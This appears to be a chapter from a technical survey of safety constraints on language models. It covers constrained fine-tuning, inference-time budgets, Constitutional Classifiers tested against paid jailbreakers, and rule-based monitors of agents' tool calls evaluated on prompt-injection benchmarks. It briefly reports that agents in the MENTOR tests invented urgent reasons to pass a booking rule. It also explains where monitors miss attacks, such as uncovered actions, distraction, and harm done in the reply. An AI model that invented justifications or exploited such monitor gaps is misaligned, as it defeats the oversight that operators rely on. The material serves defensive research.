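Testing categories of prompts separately helps when their proportions change. If every category has a failure rate of at most 0.1%, so does any mixture of them. But this holds only if the prompts within each category stay the same. It doesn't cover an attacker who finds an unusual prompt within a category or invents a new kind of attack.

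### Limiting the damage from fine-tuning

A release test can only accept or reject a finished model. Other methods work during training or generation and limit more than the average. Fine-tuning, which trains a model on new data, can weaken its refusals even if the data contain nothing harmful. A limit on average damage could still allow a few severe cases if most examples hardly change. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies a chance constraint to fine-tuning, which limits how often a quantity exceeds a threshold.

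Their method uses a fixed set of prompts with safe responses. For example i, the damage is the rise in training loss on the safe response:

Δᵢ = log π₀(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Here π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. A rise of 0.1 means the safe response has become about 10% less likely. The chance constraint allows a rise above 0.1 in at most 5% of the examples.

Counting these examples gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it. With their settings (a threshold of 0.1 and a slope of 10), the new limit is:

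average of max(0, 1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1)) ≤ 0.05

The constants cancel, so this is the same as requiring the average of max(0, Δᵢ) to be at most 0.005. Improvements count as zero in this average, so they can't offset damage to other examples. The limit is also stricter than the original chance constraint. By the formula for conditional value at risk, the average rise among the worst 5% of examples can't exceed 0.005 / 0.05, or 0.1. The original constraint would have allowed 1% of the examples to have a rise of 1 or more, which the new limit rules out.

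During training, a filter adjusts the direction of each update. With g as the amount by which the ramp average exceeds 0.05, the filter picks the direction d closest to the ordinary fine-tuning direction that satisfies:

∇g · d ≤ −κg

This is the idea behind control barrier functions, applied to a model's parameters instead of a car's position. Every Δᵢ starts at zero, so the model begins within its limit. As the model approaches the limit, the filter removes more of the part of the update that would push it over.

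The proof that the model stays within the limit assumes exact values of g and its gradient, and parameters that change continuously. Training takes discrete steps and estimates both quantities from small batches. A random batch of 10 has a 60% chance of containing none of the worst 5% of examples, so the filter may allow an update it should have changed. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety buffer to g, which makes violations less likely but doesn't make the proof apply.

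The researchers first trained three models on 5,000 safe responses, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They used a classifier to judge the models' responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts. The table shows the results when the other half of the fine-tuning data was school maths problems.

| Model | Harmful before fine-tuning | Harmful after ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful with the constraint | Maths accuracy, ordinary | Maths accuracy, constrained |
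|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint prevented nearly all the additional harm but greatly reduced what the smallest model learned. On an easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the constraint reduced accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

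The method kept the models roughly as safe as they were before fine-tuning, but they weren't safe then. The classifier flagged 78.6% of the Llama model's responses before fine-tuning. Limiting damage on 5% of the safety examples is therefore very different from limiting harmful responses to 5%. The method bounds a training loss on fixed examples, and neither a cost model nor a person judges the model's own responses during training. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying a reward model to those responses in future work, which would introduce the errors of a learned score.

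### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the trained model's whole cost distribution with the reference policy's. It aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model exceeds any given cost level no more often than the reference policy does. Equivalently, each quantile of the trained model's cost must be no higher than the same quantile of the reference policy's cost.

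Exact dominance is difficult to train for, so RAD requires a large enough total improvement:

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and the experiments used κ = 10. Only improvements count toward the condition. Suppose training lowers the cost of the best 90% of responses by 12 and raises the cost of the worst 10% by 100. The total improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the model satisfies the condition even though its worst responses have become much worse.

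Chittepu and colleagues state that the measure doesn't by itself prove dominance. Their risk guarantee contains a term for the deterioration:

new risk ≤ reference risk − κ + total deterioration

They report that deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training, but nothing in the constraint forces it to.

Developers can give some parts of the cost range more weight. The risk in this formula is the average cost if the weights are equal, and conditional value at risk if all the weight is on the highest costs. Because RAD compares two models, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. Adding a different constant for each prompt can change it, since RAD pools the costs of all prompts before comparing the models.

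The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and tested seven weightings for RAD. By the cost model's own scores, 55% of the reference policy's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and between 88% and 97% for RAD. Two RAD versions, one with equal weights and one with the weight concentrated around a single point of the range, did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. The version that used conditional value at risk reached 97% and had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost.

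GPT-4o-mini also compared responses to HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training. The RAD version with the largest margin of wins over losses was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 30.4% of cases and more harmful in 20.7%. With equal weights, RAD won 38.0% and lost 39.8%. These results favour putting more weight on high costs, but many of the gaps were small compared with the variation across three training runs. RAD's constraint applies to cost-model scores, so even perfect dominance would not limit harm that those scores don't reflect.

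### Almost-sure safety while the model writes

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim to keep every response within a budget with probability one. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and chooses among possible continuations during generation. Like Sauté RL, it tracks the remaining budget and applies an infinite penalty once nothing is left.

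Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget almost surely, for the same reason as in Sauté RL. The proof requires nonnegative costs, so that a response can't regain budget it has already used. Safe RLHF's cost model gives safe text negative scores, so a developer would have to clip these at zero or otherwise adjust them for the theorem to apply.

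The practical system only approximates this best policy. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one and writes in blocks of several tokens:

1. Generate several possible next blocks.
2. Use a small network, called a critic, to predict from the language model's internal state whether each continuation will end within budget and how well it will do the task.
3. Give a large penalty to continuations that the critic expects to go over budget.
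4. Keep the best ones and repeat until the response is complete.

If the system can query costs for unfinished text, it can use them in place of the critic. With or without the critic, the search may fail to find a safe response among its samples. The critic can also be wrong, and the theorem covers neither problem.

With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget when the base model was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. The other 9% or so were over budget even by the cost model's own scores. With Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF, it kept 100% within budget. If this result covered all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the 95% upper bound on the share over budget would be about 0.09%.

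The Safe RLHF project also produced the cost model that scored these responses. Beaver had already been trained against that project's cost models, so its perfect score is weak evidence about harm that those models fail to detect. Human judgements would be a better check. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work, so the results don't show how the system handles users who look for text that the cost model scores as safe.

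## Runtime filters and tool-call shields for language models

InferenceGuard steers a response while the model writes it. A developer can instead veto unsafe output after the model writes it, as a shield vetoes a robot's unsafe actions. The safety proof for shields requires a rule that describes the harm, correct labels, an abstraction that includes everything that can happen, and a safe action at every step. The two common kinds of veto for language models are learned classifiers, which screen prompts and responses, and rule monitors, which check an agent's tool calls. The two kinds fail to meet different requirements of the proof.

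### Classifiers on prompts and responses

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its text filters Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers write a "constitution" of plain-language rules, generate artificial conversations from it and train the classifiers on them. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

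Refusal is nearly always available as the safe action, though it can cause harm if someone urgently needs medical information. It also comes too late for anything the user has already read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags the response at any point, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A system can also respond with something short of a full refusal. When a biology question triggers the filter on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, the system switches to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

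The abstraction matters little for text, because the filter doesn't have to predict how an environment will respond. But the constitution in the published tests covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these classifiers are not meant to stop fraud or harassment.

The weakness of these filters is that the label "harmful" is only a classifier's prediction. No theorem limits how often that prediction is wrong, so any argument for using the filters depends on measured error rates.

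### Detection and false refusals

In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The second generation works in two stages. A probe first screens all traffic, using very little compute to classify the guarded model's internal activations. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the prompt and response together, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and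 the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

They also paid people to attack this system and three others. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Refusals on live traffic | Attack attempts | High-risk attacks found | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) |
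|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models and some of the test questions also differed. Paid participants found no attack that made the third system answer every question in detail, but experts outside the programme later used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for it (attacks that work on most questions in a domain).

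Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the older system. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all flagged traffic, including any requests that were harmful.

Newer figures cover only one side of the trade-off, because they do not measure how much harm the new safeguards miss. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. An update in August 2026 cut the biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now have the model search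 for software vulnerabilities. That part of the improvement comes from a looser rule, not a more accurate classifier.

DynaGuard-8B is an open model that reads a policy in ordinary English and judges whether an agent is following it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested it on Qwen3-32B, another open model, acting as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The guard raised the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed the policy from 37.7% to 77.1%, but the share in which it both followed the policy and completed the task fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. With malicious users, harmful outcomes occurred in 19.6% of runs with the guard and 13.7% without it, a difference of only three runs out of 51. These figures measure compliance with a shop's policy, so they can't be compared directly with the rates for jailbreaks.

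### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 blocked requests, or about 9%, are harmful.

If the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, the share of flagged requests that are harmful would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. The false-alarm rate and the proportion of all requests that are harmful affect this share far more, as the table shows for a detection rate of 95%.

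| Harmful requests | False-alarm rate | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 16% |

A company that closed an account after every block would, in most of these cases, mainly close the accounts of innocent people.

The 0.05% refusal rate on Claude's traffic therefore doesn't show how many refusals were justified. If 1 request in 100,000 were harmful and the system caught 95% of the harmful ones, only about 2% of its refusals would be correct. The rate does limit how common harmful requests of this kind could have been. At 95% detection, the limit is about 1 in 1,900, since a higher share would have pushed the refusal rate above 0.05%.

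Using two stages makes false alarms less disruptive. The probe escalates about 110 exchanges to the second stage for every one that the system refuses, so most of its false alarms use a little computation and the user never notices them.

A determined attacker's requests, by contrast, are nearly all harmful, so false alarms hardly matter. The bigger problem is the 5% of harmful requests that the classifier misses, because the attacker can keep trying.

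### One tool call through Agent-C

A tool call is much easier to check than a paragraph. To look up an order, for example, an agent writes a function's name and arguments in a fixed format, and nothing happens until another program runs the function. That program can first check the call against a rule. Rules such as a $42 limit on refunds or a required order of calls can be checked without judgement.

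Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to check such rules while the model is still writing the call. In one of their examples, from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, the shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In Agent-C's language, the rule is roughly that before `get_order_details` runs, `find_user_id_by_email` must have returned a user, and that user must own the order. A simulated customer called Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives her order number.

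1. The model writes a call to `get_order_details` with that number.
2. Agent-C reads the order's owner from the shop's database.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and asks a logic solver whether any continuation of this record could satisfy the rule. No identity check precedes the call, so the answer is no.
4. Agent-C discards the call before it runs, and the model writes another. With an open model, Agent-C can rewind to the start of the function name. With a commercial model, it has to send the prompt again.
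5. The model calls `find_user_id_by_email`, which the rule allows, and the function returns a user ID.
6. The model asks for the order details again. The ID matches the owner, so the function runs.

In the same task, the agent guarded by DynaGuard looked up the order at once and disclosed its details to an unverified customer.

If the model can't produce a permitted call within a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C substitutes one that only records an error message. This call changes no data and no rule mentions it, so a safe action is always available. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules before a call that Agent-C lets through, it still complies afterward. They also prove that every session that ends normally complies with the whole specification.

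The second result doesn't guarantee that sessions will end normally. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens and needs approval to close one. Agent-C would allow the agent to open a file, because some continuation includes an approval. If the approver always refuses, the session can never end normally. A safety game with a limit on session length would have blocked the agent from opening the file, because it accounts for every answer the approver might give.

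The proofs also assume that no other process changes the database while Agent-C is using it. Under that assumption, the results match the theory. The table covers the shop tasks. AgentSpec is an earlier system that checks calls against written rules.

| Agent | Monitor | Policy followed, ordinary users | Task completed within policy | Harmful outcome, malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
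| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

The theorem predicts perfect compliance when the test applies the same written policy, so the increase in completed tasks is more informative. The agents probably completed more tasks because a rejected call prompts the model to try a permitted one. However, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

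### Manuals, contracts and recorded attacks

Language models can help write rules like the one about Sofia Li's order. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to translate a company's manual into logic, then computes a shield from that logic by solving a game between the agent and its tools. In the paper's example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance first, may not book a flight under 500 km, and may book business class only if economy is full and there is an urgent reason.

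MENTOR also marks the calls that bring the task closer to completion. An agent that receives only a refusal may keep repeating the blocked call, so MENTOR suggests a permitted next step. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while a booking is outstanding.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) writes each rule as a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount. A shield that strictly follows the game construction allows everything once its abstraction fails, whereas a contract monitor reports the broken assumption separately and can withhold the offending input from the agent.

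| System | Test | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | MANTRA, office operations, GPT-5.4 mini | Tasks that succeed in all five runs | 62% | 77% |
| MENTOR | AgentOrca, banking, Qwen3 | Tasks that succeed in all five runs | 37% | 80% |
| Contracts | SOPBench, seven services, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | 32% | 98% |
| Contracts | SOPBench, seven services, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Permitted tasks completed | 91% | 90% |
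| Contracts | AgentDojo recordings, GPT-4o | Successful attacks | 47.7% | 11.1% |

Success in all five runs is a demanding measure because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time meets it on only 59% of tasks. MENTOR's benefit also varied. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of shop tasks, the score rose only from 23% to 26%, well within the margin of error.

The SOPBench result is the strongest evidence that exact rules can be both safe and useful. Putting the rules in the agent's prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks but reduced completion of permitted tasks to 64%. Having a second language model judge each call blocked 98% but reduced completion to 24%. With a weaker agent, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98% because their verdicts don't depend on the agent's ability. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the system grew out of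 the company's software, so an independent test would be valuable.

The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether instructions hidden in emails or search results can divert an agent. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs using contracts, rules that blocked a call if its target came from such material and was not on a list of legitimate targets. A learned classifier stopped slightly more attacks, letting 7.95% succeed, but the agent then completed 41.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71.8% under the contracts. However, the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a monitor in real use would not have.

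*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five generic rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. An existing monitoring program applied the rules to recorded runs. It flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks in which each step looks harmless on its own. It also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's ordinary runs. At the AgentDojo rates, if 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.24% of flagged runs would be attacks.

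The rules performed poorly because the recorded runs lacked the history the rules needed. AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and no chance to ask for approval, so none of its 6,899 runs includes an approval, and the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. When Kekatos and colleagues instead flagged only payments to recipients absent from earlier account records, false alarms on the banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

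How much a live monitor could have prevented depends on when a rule fired. In AgentDojo, a rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in the remaining 29.9%.

### Where exact enforcement ends

A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow harm that the rule doesn't cover. In STAC, 136 of the 483 attacks ended in an action that none of the five generic rules covered, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter. A rule can also cover the right action but be too weak. Agent-C's identity check requires only an email address that matches the order, so someone who knows a customer's email address and order number could pass it.

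Translating the policy into formulas is another source of error. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and zip code, but the example formula mentions only email. On its own, it would reject a customer who had given a name and zip code. Anand and colleagues have one language model write the formulas and another write test cases from the same manual, then resolve any disagreements. As they acknowledge, agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. An error that both models make would go undetected. Compliance also dropped when they used weaker models for this step.

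Some labels need judgement even when the tool call is structured. The business-class rule depends on whether the trip is urgent, and agents in the MENTOR tests often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR uses another language model to extract the reason from the original request. This blocks invented reasons, but the shield then depends on that model reading the request correctly. Keyword matching is no safer. The monitor built by Kekatos and colleagues at first treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

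Most of the unsafe conversations in R-Judge, a set of recorded agent conversations, involved harms such as bad advice or leaked private information, which don't show in the order of calls. The five generic rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe conversations and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues caught 87% of the unsafe conversations with contracts written from R-Judge's own list of risks. Rules tailored to known dangers can therefore do much better, but this result doesn't show how they would handle new ones.

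Finally, some effects never pass through the monitored interface. Of the AgentDojo attacks that the contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others did their damage in its written reply. Even when there is a call to check, its effects may not be clear. A monitor can check the exact text of a shell command but can't in general work out everything the command will do. And if a tool's result breaks a rule, withholding the result from the agent doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

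### Training with the filter on

These teams all added a filter to a finished language model rather than training the model with the filter on. Kekatos and colleagues leave how agents adapt to a live shield for future work. The closest evidence is the Snake experiment, in which agents trained behind a shield won fewer games than the other agents once the shield was turned off.

When developers remove a filter that played no part in training, the model behaves as it did before they added it. Agent-C made the system safe but left the model unchanged. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the shop's policy in 76% of runs with malicious users, although the policy was in its prompt. This matters most for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

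Training with the filter on lets the agent practise recovering from a block. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% under the contracts because the agent didn't try again after receiving the explanation of a blocked call. But as with the overridden valve in the water tank, the agent may keep proposing blocked calls unless it is penalised for them.

The risk of such a penalty depends on the type of filter. An exact rule misses nothing within its scope, but the agent may still learn to reach the same result by a route that no rule covers. A learned classifier becomes a cost model when its verdicts are used as a penalty, with the risk of over-optimisation described earlier. A probe has a further weakness because it reads the model's internal activations. Training changes these activations, so a probe fitted before training might not work afterwards.

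As a reasonable compromise, developers could train agents with exact monitors on, penalise blocked calls, and keep at least one text classifier out of the training signal as a separate check. They could also run some training in a sandbox with the monitors off, where the agent can learn from the consequences of violations without hurting anyone. They could then test the finished model with the monitors on and off, as Könighofer and colleagues did with Snake, to measure how much it relies on them.
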